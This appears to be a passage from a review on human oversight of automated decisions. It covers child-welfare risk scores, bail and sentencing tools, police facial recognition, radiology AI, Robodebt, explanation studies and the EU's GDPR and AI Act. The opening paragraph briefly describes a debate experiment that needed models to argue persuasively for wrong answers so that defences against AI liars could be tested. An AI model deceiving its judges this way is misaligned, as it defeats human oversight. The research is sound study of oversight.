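*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a New York University team's attempt to test human judges who could not code by asking them which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. The team abandoned the project after two pilots, chiefly because models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus did not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. Irving and Askell had feared this difficulty, since a defence against skilled liars is hard to test without skilled liars.

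There is little evidence from practice either. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) states that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such procedures in production.

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes replace the judge. A person or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows from the ones before. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem is true given its starting assumptions, even if no human can follow the argument. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but they don't have to judge the proof itself.

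Most decisions that people oversee cannot be checked this way. A loan officer can confirm that a direct debit failed, but no program can prove that the woman will repay the loan, or that a bank should lend to someone with a 31% chance of default.

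## Field studies of officials and clinicians who work with AI systems

Staff who answer a child-welfare hotline face a problem similar to the loan officer's. They must decide whether to send an investigator to a family when nobody can prove in advance that a child will come to harm. Since 2016, hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a risk score to help them decide, and several research teams have studied how they use it.

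Field studies like these capture conditions that experiments usually leave out, such as a full caseload, managers who count overrides, fear of blame if a child is hurt, and staff's own knowledge of a case. But they rarely have a control group, and often nobody learns what the right decision would have been.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

When someone reports suspected neglect, a call screener questions the caller, looks up the family's records and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool uses county records to predict, among other things, how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years, and shows a score from 1 to 20. A supervisor then makes the final decision on whether to investigate. If the predicted risk of removal scores 18 or more, the tool flags the report for "mandatory" investigation, which only a supervisor can override.

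For more than a year after its launch, a technical fault made the tool read some entries in families' records as zero, so it displayed wrong scores. Researchers could not ethically have introduced such a fault on purpose. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and examined decisions on 11,802 reports.

Staff investigated 66% of the cases that the tool flagged as mandatory, but only 57% of those it flagged wrongly. They therefore overrode 43% of the wrong flags and fewer than 34% of the correct ones. This shows a modest ability to tell wrong flags from correct ones, although some of the wrongly flagged families may have needed a visit anyway.

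Call screeners did better when the displayed score was too low. When it was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of the reports whose true score was higher for investigation, and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores had been too low, and for 15% of the others. This suggests that the screeners had good reasons for concern.

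The screeners had heard the call and could read the correct records in the county's database, because the fault affected only the tool's inputs. They had also learned to do the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues were unsure whether an explanation would have helped. If the tool had displayed its inputs, staff might have discovered the fault, or they might have trusted the display and stopped reading the original records.

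A screener could correct for a wrong score without knowing it was wrong, by judging the family on other evidence. That protects that family, but the county doesn't learn from it that its software is misreading other families' records.

### What the call screeners knew

In 2021 researchers visited the office to see how staff made these decisions. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) draws on about 37.5 hours of observation and interviews with nine call screeners and four supervisors. Two supervisors made 14 decisions with the tool in just an hour and a half.

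Staff often knew something about a family that changed the meaning of its records. In one case the score seemed high because of a child's father, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another the score was low, but a possibly dangerous relative was staying with the family. Screeners also recognised "retaliation reports", in which separated parents repeatedly report each other. Each report can raise the score, even if the child is safe.

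The county published the tool's technical documentation but deliberately told staff little about it, for fear that they would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. Staff experimented instead, betting on scores before running the tool and sometimes running it with and without a family member to see what changed. Many of their guesses were right, but some believed that more people in a report always meant a higher score, when additional children lowered it. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 for no apparent reason.

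Four of the nine screeners had never done the job without the tool. Bainbridge's concern about operators who take over a plant that is already automated applies to them. De-Arteaga and colleagues had asked whether such staff would be as good at correcting the tool's errors as those who had worked without it, but neither study could answer that question.

### Pressure to agree

Some Allegheny staff agreed with scores they thought were wrong. An experiment that records only whether people follow advice would count this as reliance on the AI. The staff knew that an analytics team met monthly to discuss how often they overrode mandatory flags. Nobody had told them of a limit, but they felt they had exceeded it in some months. One supervisor described helping screeners with such cases "because you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

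Staff who overrode a flag also had to write an explanation. The tool's designers intended this to encourage reflection, but staff found it tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. The replies they did get tended to explain why the score was right. Some stopped sending feedback, so the county lost a source of information about the tool's mistakes.

Agreeing with a mandatory flag also caused problems. Each unnecessary investigation intruded on a family and took up a caseworker's time, and caseworkers complained to supervisors about such visits. Because caseworkers never saw the score, a supervisor could not easily explain that it had prompted the decision. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, observe that machine outputs can acquire authority through an organisation's rules, and the mandatory flag is a clear example. A supervisor who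 defers to the flag still signs the decision, so she risks becoming a moral crumple zone, blamed for an error that the system prompted.

Part of the disagreement was about the purpose of the decision. Staff wanted to know whether a child was safe now, while the tool predicted events over the next two years. An administrator could see an override as distrust of the tool when the supervisor was judging the child's immediate safety.

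### Did staff reduce racial disparities?

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared staff decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child the algorithmic tool scored at 15 or more. After the county supplied better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) recalculated the results in an *Extended Analysis*. Under the score-only policy, the county would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

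Few staff had set out to narrow the gap. One of the researchers writes in a blog post with the same title, for the research group GroupLens (2022), that most staff considered the narrowing a side effect of looking at each family's whole situation. They thought the tool scored families too high for past contact with public services, which was more common among Black families. One worker looked at old criminal and medical records only for evidence about the drug use alleged in the current report.

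The new data also reversed the comparison between the tool alone and staff using it. The tool alone was more accurate in the first analysis (51.0% against 46.5%) but less accurate in the second (48.4% against 50.4%). Both results are weak evidence about who made better decisions, because the researchers counted an investigation as correct if the child was later removed from home or soon reported again. Investigating a family can itself lead to a removal, and nobody can know what would have happened to the same child after the opposite decision.

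In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026), Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical" because the county never meant to use it without staff. They compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, staff were about 11 percentage points more likely to investigate reports involving Black children. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points smaller, mostly because of changes among high-risk reports. Two of the three authors helped to develop the tool. Their method assumes that nothing else changed the gap at the same time, though they found no sign of different trends beforehand.

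Advice with a larger racial gap can lead to decisions with a smaller one, as an invented example shows. Suppose 60 of every 100 Black families and 40 of every 100 white families get high scores. Before the tool, staff investigate 80% of the high-scoring Black families but only 60% of the high-scoring white ones. The tool leads them to investigate 80% of both. They investigate 30% of all other families both before and after. The racial gap in investigation rates falls from 18 percentage points to 10, even though the gap in high scores is 20 points.

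| Who decides | Black families investigated (of 100) | White families investigated (of 100) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| Staff with the tool | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Tool alone, investigating every high score | 60 | 40 | 20 |

Staff can therefore have reduced the tool's disparities even if the tool also reduced disparities in staff decisions. The gap in the example shrinks because staff investigate more white families, so whether this is an improvement depends on whether those families needed a visit.

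### Scores that rarely changed a decision

In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers discuss each report. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings about 207 reports. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see a risk score. Those teams were supposed to form a first view before looking at it, much as in the standard experiment on AI advice. They spent about 12 minutes on each report.

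The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and looked again at some unexplained cuts. Teams ignored scores near the middle of the scale, which one caseworker called "useless" for a yes-or-no decision. They never questioned a score that matched their own judgment, but when a score didn't match, they usually looked for faults in the tool instead of reconsidering. Their criticisms were often reasonable, since the tool used past records and didn't take into account the current allegation, but questioning only the scores they disagreed with could also leave a team's own mistakes uncorrected.

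A score might still help people who rarely follow it. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, ran a randomised trial in another Colorado county, so they had a control group, which most field studies lack. For a randomly chosen share of the trial's 4,681 reports, teams could consult a score predicting the child's risk of entering foster care, and they did so in at least 73% of decisions. Children whose cases came with a score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the control group.

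Teams chose different families to investigate, and more of the children they investigated were at risk of harm, although they did not carry out more investigations overall or investigate more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score saved them the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they paid more attention to who lived in the home and what had recently changed. Measuring only how often teams followed the score would not have revealed this benefit.

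The trial also judged decisions by hospital records, which, unlike later removals, do not depend on a caseworker's opinion. Its other results are less certain. Differences in harm between racial and income groups shrank, but the change was not statistically significant, and only 4% of the children were Black. Grimon and Mills conclude that teams with the score would also outperform the algorithm alone, but they had to estimate this because the county could not legally let an algorithm decide.

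### Judges who depart from risk scores

American judges have used risk scores to decide bail and sentences, but overriding the scores has not always helped the people affected. The economist Alex Albright studied Kentucky, where judges saw a score and a recommendation before setting bail. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary of her 2019 paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often, so white defendants benefited more from the recommendations. Cheng and colleagues contrast this with Allegheny County, where human discretion narrowed the tool's racial gap.

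Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia, where judges received a score predicting the risk of reoffending for some people convicted of non-violent crimes. Defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, but reoffending did not clearly fall. One reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants, who scored highly because they are more likely to reoffend. This leniency followed a long tradition of holding young people less responsible for their crimes, and did not come from better information than the tool had. Predictions of reoffending do not take responsibility into account, and counting the leniency as an error would assume that preventing crime is the only purpose of a sentence.

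Judges also accept some kinds of mistaken advice more readily than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland, where people had miscalculated some sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, judges tended to accept recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and discount those that were mistakenly harsh. Randomised evidence from courts is scarce, and Grimon and Mills note that a trial by Kosuke Imai and colleagues involved only one judge.

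### Facial recognition on London streets

The sociologist Pete Fussey and the human-rights lawyer Daragh Murray observed six trials of live facial recognition by London's Metropolitan Police in 2018 and 2019. Software compared the faces of passers-by on camera with a list of wanted people. When it reported a match, officers compared the two pictures and decided whether to stop the person.

Fussey and Murray could analyse 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, but four disappeared into the crowd. The officers' check prevented some stops, but 14 of the 22 people they did stop, nearly two-thirds, were not the person on the list.

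An officer could see the person's face and behaviour, but usually could not establish their identity without making the stop that the check was meant to justify. Fussey and Murray described a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to treat a match as a reason to act. Nobody identified the 16 people whose matches officers rejected, so there is no way to calculate how well officers told true matches from false ones. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites their research when arguing that governments should stop relying on human oversight as a safeguard.

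### Doctors and AI findings

Doctors can sometimes check an AI finding against a later test, but they have to decide what to do before the test result arrives. Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The radiologists used AI tools to diagnose breast and lung cancer and to estimate the age of children's bones. The tools did not explain their findings, and doctors in all three departments became less certain when a finding differed from their own view.

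Only the lung specialists regularly investigated their disagreements with the AI and used its findings to revise their judgement. The others tended either to ignore the AI or to accept its result without much thought. This pattern reflected the departments' different working practices and the time it took to investigate a disagreement, not only individual trust. The study, reported in 2022, did not measure whether patients received more accurate diagnoses.

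A 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland is relevant to Bainbridge's concern about fading skills. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 procedures that doctors at four centres performed without AI, either before or after the centres introduced an AI system that points out growths. The share of procedures in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% afterwards. Doctors may have come to depend on the system, but the study had no control group, and changes in patients or workload could also have contributed.

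### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an agency removes routine human checks and then disregards the people who find errors. From 2015 the government used it to recover suspected welfare overpayments. The scheme compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records, without using machine learning. If the two did not match and the person supplied no further evidence, it spread the annual income evenly across the year.

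Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she claimed benefits. Averaging her earnings over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she correctly reported no income, and so creates a debt she does not owe.

Staff had previously investigated such mismatches, for instance by asking employers for pay records. The new scheme removed most of this work and left people to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

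Some people inside the system had recognised the problem early. The royal commission into the scheme, which reported in 2023, heard from Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who had warned the head of her department in 2017 that the scheme was producing false debts. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and he repeated this in later cases. His rulings were private. An appeal could have led to a public ruling on the whole scheme, but the government did not appeal and continued to use averaging as its only evidence until November 2019.

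## Interviews, surveys and workshops on what people need

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her department about Robodebt on her own initiative, but many people who use AI systems or are affected by their decisions never get the chance to say what would help them understand or correct those systems. Researchers have therefore asked such people in interviews, surveys, workshops and citizens' juries.

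### Whose interests an explanation serves

AI researchers had already assumed a great deal about what people want. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, collected more than 100 publications that presented explanations as essential to some interest. They listed 29 interests, from privacy to scientific insight, and matched them to five groups of people. They discussed two interests for each group:

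| Group | In the loan case | Interests |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people | The applicant | Fairness, ethical treatment |
| Users | The loan officer | A usable system, the right amount of trust in it |
| Developers | The people who built the model | Checking that it works as intended, improving its performance |
| Deployers | The managers who adopted it | Acceptance by staff, compliance with the law |
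| Regulators | The financial authority | Trustworthy systems, accountability for mistakes |

These interests can conflict. The managers want the officer to accept the system, but he needs to know when to reject its advice. An explanation that only makes him more willing to use the system meets the managers' need without helping him make that judgment.

Langer and colleagues also distinguish finding out whether a system is fair from making it fair. Learning that her postcode counted against her tells the applicant more about the bank's fairness, but the bank won't treat people more fairly until someone changes the model. They also don't think every interest should prevail. A job applicant may want to know exactly why she scored badly on a selection test, but the answer could help future applicants game the test.

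Most of the publications claimed, without testing, that explanations served these interests. Where a publication did not specify who held an interest, Langer and colleagues usually assigned it by common sense. The table is therefore better read as a set of hypotheses about what people want than as a record of what they said. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) still uses their five groups for work on the AI Act.

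### The question bank

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 designers and other product staff at IBM, whose products included tools for doctors and supply-chain managers. The researchers brought a "question bank", a set of cards with questions that existing explanation methods could answer. Some cards covered the whole system, including its training data, accuracy and general logic. Others covered single outputs, such as why the system gave one answer and not another, and what would change the answer. The designers said which questions their users asked and, if time allowed, ranked the cards.

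"Why?" and "why not?" were often the top-ranked questions, and users of every product asked them, typically after a surprising output. This fits Lipton's view that people explain a fact by contrast with what they expected. The available tools could help explain an output but not why it differed from an expected alternative. One designer complained that LIME could attribute a poor sales forecast to a garment's boot cut but not show whether a skinny cut would sell better.

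Questions about what would change the answer did not rank high, and the designers reported only three such questions from users. This counts against the counterfactual explanations that some lawyers and philosophers favour, but few commercial products offered them at the time, and people seldom ask for a feature they have never seen. Several designers thought of uses for them after reading the card. Most of the users were also professionals in the loan officer's position, and a refused applicant would probably ask what she could change much sooner than he would.

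To the researchers' surprise, accuracy repeatedly ranked near the bottom of the things people wanted to know. Designers feared that lay users would misread the figures, or that a system would perform worse in practice than in tests. They also dismissed confidence scores, which estimate how likely an output is to be correct, because users could not tell what to do with them. Such information still matters despite the low demand, because an officer who does not know how often the system is wrong can hardly decide how much to rely on it.

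The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which the cards covered 124. The rest included questions about what a term meant, how the system would change over time, and what had happened to other people who used it. Liao and colleagues added those that applied to AI products generally to the question bank. Liao, Pribić and colleagues later built a design method around such questions in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021). The bank still reflects what designers at one company believed about their users, because the researchers did not interview the users.

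### What colleagues did with earlier advice

In *Expanding Explainability*, Ehsan, Liao and colleagues studied people's interest in the experience of others. They interviewed 29 users and practitioners about an imagined AI tool for sales staff that would show how colleagues had responded to its earlier advice. They called this *social transparency*. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) describes it as adding a note to each output of who did what, when and why. Writing these notes doesn't require access to the model, so the method works even for a system bought from an outside company.

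Suppose the loan officer reads in a note that a colleague overrode a similar score last month because a failed direct debit had caused the missed payment. He then has a reason to check the account history, which no list of feature weights would have given him. New call screeners in Allegheny County could have learned from such notes to recognise retaliation reports.

Notes on colleagues' past decisions could also spread bad habits. Allegheny staff sometimes agreed with scores they thought were wrong because managers counted overrides. A record of those decisions would have shown widespread agreement with the tool and encouraged more of it. Notes with names on them would also make staff easier to monitor. Interviews about an imagined tool can show that people find the idea useful, but not how they would behave after a year of reading one another's decisions.

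### Two citizens' juries

Unlike designers and sales staff, who encounter AI systems at work, members of the public more often encounter them as applicants, patients or suspects. In February 2019, two citizens' juries considered what the public wanted. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law in the UK, commissioned the juries with a patient-safety research centre in Manchester. The ICO was preparing guidance on explaining AI decisions with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.

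Each jury, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, brought together 18 people chosen to resemble the population of England. They spent five days hearing experts and debating, and received £500 each. For four imagined decisions, they chose between a system that was 75% accurate and fully explained its decisions, one that was 85% accurate and partly explained them, and one that was 95% accurate and explained nothing. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, reported the votes of all 36 jurors:

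| Decision | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation | Called an explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Matching a kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Offering an offender rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

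In the medical cases, jurors wanted a fast and correct decision and thought patients could do little with the reasons for it. In the other two cases, they wanted people to be able to challenge a decision, do better next time and check for bias. They cared less about accuracy in recruitment because they doubted that a job has one best candidate. The juries did not consider loans, but a refused borrower's case looks more like the job applicant's than the stroke patient's, because she can contest an error or change her finances.

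The preference for accuracy in medicine is understandable, because the opaque system made 5 errors in every 100 decisions and the fully explained one made 25. To match the opaque system, people would have had to use the explanations to correct 20 of those 25 errors.

But the way the organisers presented the choice may have influenced the votes. One juror said of the kidney patients, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". That applies to a patient who gets a kidney, but one whom the system has passed over several times might well want to know how it chooses. According to the ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019), some people from industry who discussed the results similarly doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined receiving a wrong diagnosis themselves. Others said that accurate systems can be explained too, which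 would make the choice a false one. Jurors also heard from a patient waiting for a kidney, but on recruitment they heard from agency staff instead of job applicants.

The recruitment result is also less clear than it looks from the total. Manchester's jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose the middle one.

No juror thought that every AI decision needed an explanation, and only one wanted explanations in settings where a human would not normally give them. This is close to the position of Zerilli and his colleagues, who objected to holding machines to a higher standard than people.

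Surveys can give a different impression when respondents aren't told that explanations may reduce accuracy. Before the juries met, 23 of the 36 jurors said they were uncomfortable with leaving more decisions entirely to computers as accuracy improved. A national survey of 2,074 adults found the same proportion, 64%. Yet most of the jurors later chose the unexplained system for both medical decisions. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 doctors preferred explainable AI, but nobody had asked them how much accuracy they would give up for explanations.

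### Explanation styles and perceived justice

The ICO did not ask jurors what an explanation should contain. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, had already compared four styles:

- **Input influence** lists the facts that counted for or against the person, with a weight for each.
- **Sensitivity** states how far each fact would have to change to alter the decision, much as a counterfactual explanation does.
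- **Case-based** explanations describe a similar person from the training data and what happened to them.
- **Demographic** explanations give statistics for people of the same age, gender or occupation.

Participants read about fictional people who had received unfavorable automated decisions, such as being refused a bank loan or denied an insurer's cheapest rate. They then rated whether they understood the process, whether it used appropriate facts, whether it was fair, and whether the person deserved the result.

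In the 19 interviews for "It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage", several participants objected to statistical prediction as such, including the one whose words became the title. Reuben Binns later defended a similar intuition in his argument for individual justice. Others disliked that nobody could negotiate with a computer, which no style of explanation would change. Participants valued information that a person could act on. One approved of telling a rejected loan applicant what income would have been enough, while another saw no use in the statistic that 1.5% of women had had their accounts frozen.

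Two online studies measured how much the style of an explanation mattered. In one, 325 people each saw either a single style throughout or no explanation, and differences between the scenarios hid any effect of style. In the other, 65 people each compared all four styles, and style did affect their ratings. The larger study is closer to the situation of a real applicant, who usually gets one letter in one style, and it suggests that rewording the letter may do little to make a refusal feel fair. The researchers left one scenario out of the online studies, in which an algorithm chose which passengers would lose their seats on an overbooked flight, because interviewees had found this so unfair.

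Binns and colleagues measured how just people thought the decisions were, but did not test whether the explanations accurately described a real model. They warned that an explanation could make a decision seem fairer by exploiting people's biases. A bank that used only these ratings to choose its explanation letters might pick the most reassuring one, whether or not it was accurate.

### What overseers asked for

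*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* used co-design workshops to study what helps the person who checks an AI system. Twelve people who had marked tests before took part, in two groups of three computer-science students and two groups of three psychology researchers. Each group had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants then discussed what they had needed and, in another session, designed a better screen on paper.

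Most participants had started by marking everything again, and one said the layout of the answers led them back to old marking habits. So they first asked for a clear statement of what an overseer is supposed to do. They also wanted to see the AI's strengths, weaknesses and reasoning, to feel that their work mattered, and to have contact with other people.

Some of their designs gave the overseer less to do. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each mark because it encouraged people to mark every test. Some participants preferred asking the AI to reconsider an answer to correcting the mark themselves. Such designs might keep an overseer focused on the system as a whole, but if the AI repeats its mistake and she cannot overrule it, they could weaken what Sterz and colleagues call causal power.

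The researchers compared these requests with SMART, a theory of work design in which good work is stimulating, lets people master it, gives them autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. Under this theory, an overseer's boredom is a fault in the job, not the person. Participants found rechecking easy answers boring and tiring, and odd or borderline ones more engaging. One participant looked for students the AI had wrongly failed, and had a better experience than the others because the work helped someone.

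A screen could therefore put borderline cases first, or those where the AI is least confident. But an overseer who looks only at these will miss errors the AI makes confidently in ordinary cases. Another problem is that checking students who narrowly failed finds marks that are too low but not those that are too high. Adding a few randomly chosen answers would guard against both problems, though it would bring back some of the boredom.

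Workshop participants could check the answers however they liked, but many did not know what they were responsible for and found the freedom frustrating. The researchers conclude that overseers need choices within a clearly defined role. They also recommend giving overseers feedback, such as how many students passed because someone corrected the AI, though a loan officer would rarely get such feedback on refusals.

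Participants also wanted company, so one group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing funny answers, and another added a penguin that danced when a student did well. Some wanted to talk to the AI as a colleague, which the researchers warn could make overseers rely on the AI too much. None of the participants oversaw AI for a living, and nobody tested whether the new screens helped them catch more errors.

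### When people want something that does not help

Confidence scores are an example of how stated wishes can mislead a designer. IBM's designers dismissed them, while three of the four workshop groups asked for them. These opinions don't establish whether the scores help, and the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect.

People may also want an explanation but not change their behavior when they get it. Binns and colleagues cite a study in which readers using a news recommender said they wanted reasons for its suggestions, but getting them did not change how many articles they opened. The reasons may still have satisfied their curiosity, which is a legitimate purpose for an explanation. For a doctor or a loan officer, though, satisfying curiosity is a poor substitute for making better decisions.

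People can also fail to ask for something that would help them. An applicant who assumes her file is correct won't request a link to her payment record, even though the record might show the failed direct debit.

In Langer and colleagues' model, an explanation serves an interest only by improving someone's understanding. To find out whether the explanations people ask for help them, researchers should therefore measure understanding as well as the final outcome. For example, a bank could send some rejected applicants the full list of factors they asked for and others a link to the records behind the main factor. It could then ask both groups why it had refused them, and count how many in each group found a false entry in their records.

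## How this research shaped laws, guidance and standards

The main texts require explanations and human oversight, but no European law makes a bank test whether its explanations help anyone find a mistake. Some of the texts' wording resembles the research, but laws seldom cite studies, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. Better evidence is a text's use of a term that researchers coined, or a record of who asked for a clause. Dates can also rule out influence, for example when a text was written before the research was done.

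### The GDPR and the "token gesture"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision.

The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a loophole. A bank could have an employee click "approve" under every score and argue that a person had decided. European data-protection authorities tried to prevent this in 2018 with guidance, quoted by Green, that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Britain's ICO also wrote that Article 22 still applies when a human has "rubber-stamped" a decision. Both expected reviewers to have the authority to change the result and to weigh all the relevant information.

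Green found that policies on human oversight rarely cite evidence about how people work with algorithms, though he names the ICO's guidance among the exceptions. The policies that do cite such evidence mostly use it to warn that people rely too much on a system's advice.

The guidance also suggests that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. The rate of agreement is a poor test, because even a careful reviewer will nearly always agree with a system that is rarely wrong.

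### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender a poor score for an applicant, and the lender refused the loan. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but called the weights a trade secret. It also argued that only the lender had made a decision.

The Court of Justice rejected that argument on 7 December 2023. It held that producing a score is an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a contract. Otherwise the applicant could be left without the information, because the agency holding it would have no duty to disclose it and the lender would not have it to disclose. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, reports that the Court's adviser, Advocate General Pikamäe, read Article 15 as covering both the method of calculation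 and "the reasons for a certain result". The Court confirmed a right to an explanation in its Dun & Bradstreet ruling of February 2025.

The Court's test, whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score, concerns behaviour of the kind that field researchers study. Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, hardly ever changed a decision because of a score, while staff in Allegheny County felt pressure to accept one. The same score could therefore count as a decision in one office and only as information in another.

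### From autonomy to risk

In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published the ethics guidelines that distinguish a human in the loop, on the loop and in command. The guidelines list "human agency and oversight" first among seven requirements for trustworthy AI. According to Green, the group relied on oversight to protect people's rights and did not name any uses of AI that should be off limits.

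The AI Act kept the guidelines' requirement for human oversight but changed its purpose. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), legal researchers in Leuven, point out in *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness* that the guidelines connect oversight with human autonomy, whereas under the Act it should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Having a person decide may be valuable in itself if the aim is autonomy, but oversight meant to reduce risk has failed if it catches no errors, and researchers can measure whether it catches any.

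*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts Article 22 of the GDPR, which seems to call for a human in the loop, with Article 14 of the AI Act, which calls for effective oversight that a human on the loop can provide. The paper argues that on-the-loop oversight, when done well, may protect people better than in-the-loop oversight.

### Article 14, clause by clause

The AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's overview of the Act lists credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan as one example. Under the Act, the company that develops a system is the provider and the organisation that uses it is the deployer. If a bank buys its credit-scoring model, the seller is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

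In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim of this oversight is to reduce risk. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the provider must either build them in or identify them for the deployer to carry out.

The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do. Sterz and colleagues compared the list with their four conditions of effective oversight:

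| Clause | The overseer must be able to | Related conditions |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice anomalies | Epistemic access |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Epistemic access, self-control |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Causal power, self-control |
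| (e) | Stop the system safely | Causal power, self-control |

Sterz and colleagues published the conditions after the European Parliament had approved the text, so the conditions cannot have shaped the list. They still help to show what the list lacks.

Clauses (a) and (c) cover the system and its output but not its input. The loan officer could understand the model's limits and interpret "31%" correctly even if the missed payment behind that figure was the bank's fault. Sterz and colleagues also find that the clauses vary in precision, from a stop button, which is a specific device, to "properly understand", which could be read in many ways.

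Clause (b) is the clearest case of research influencing the law, because psychologists had named and studied automation bias long before legislators wrote about it. But the clause covers only part of what they found. It describes relying too much on an output, which fits Skitka's errors of commission better than her errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the system gives no warning. It does not mention the opposite fault of ignoring good advice, which professionals showed in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. Sterz and colleagues wonder why the list singles out one bias when exhaustion and low motivation also matter.

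The clause will also be hard to enforce. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* notes that the clause puts the duty on the provider, although many causes of the bias lie with the deployer. For example, a software company can print a warning about automation bias on every screen, but the deployer may still require an officer to review 300 files a day.

Clause (d) gives the officer the power to override, but does not address how burdensome it is for him to use it. He would still have that power if each override required a ten-minute report.

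None of the clauses matches the condition of fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues explain that the law regulates what people do, and that its heavy penalties give organisations a reason to comply. But the racist admissions officer in their example could still have all five abilities on the list. The list also applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider need not meet every clause for every system.

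The fifth paragraph adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national legislators may waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. They can therefore exempt the police use that Fussey and Murray observed in London, where officers mostly stopped the wrong people.

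### Instructions, staff and the right to an explanation

Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output, and to supply instructions. The instructions must state the system's expected accuracy and, "when appropriate", how well it performs for particular groups. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's ability to explain its output. This information goes to the bank, so it could help the loan officer, but the applicant receives none of it directly. The accuracy figure is useful to the loan officer, even though IBM's designers ranked accuracy low among their users' questions.

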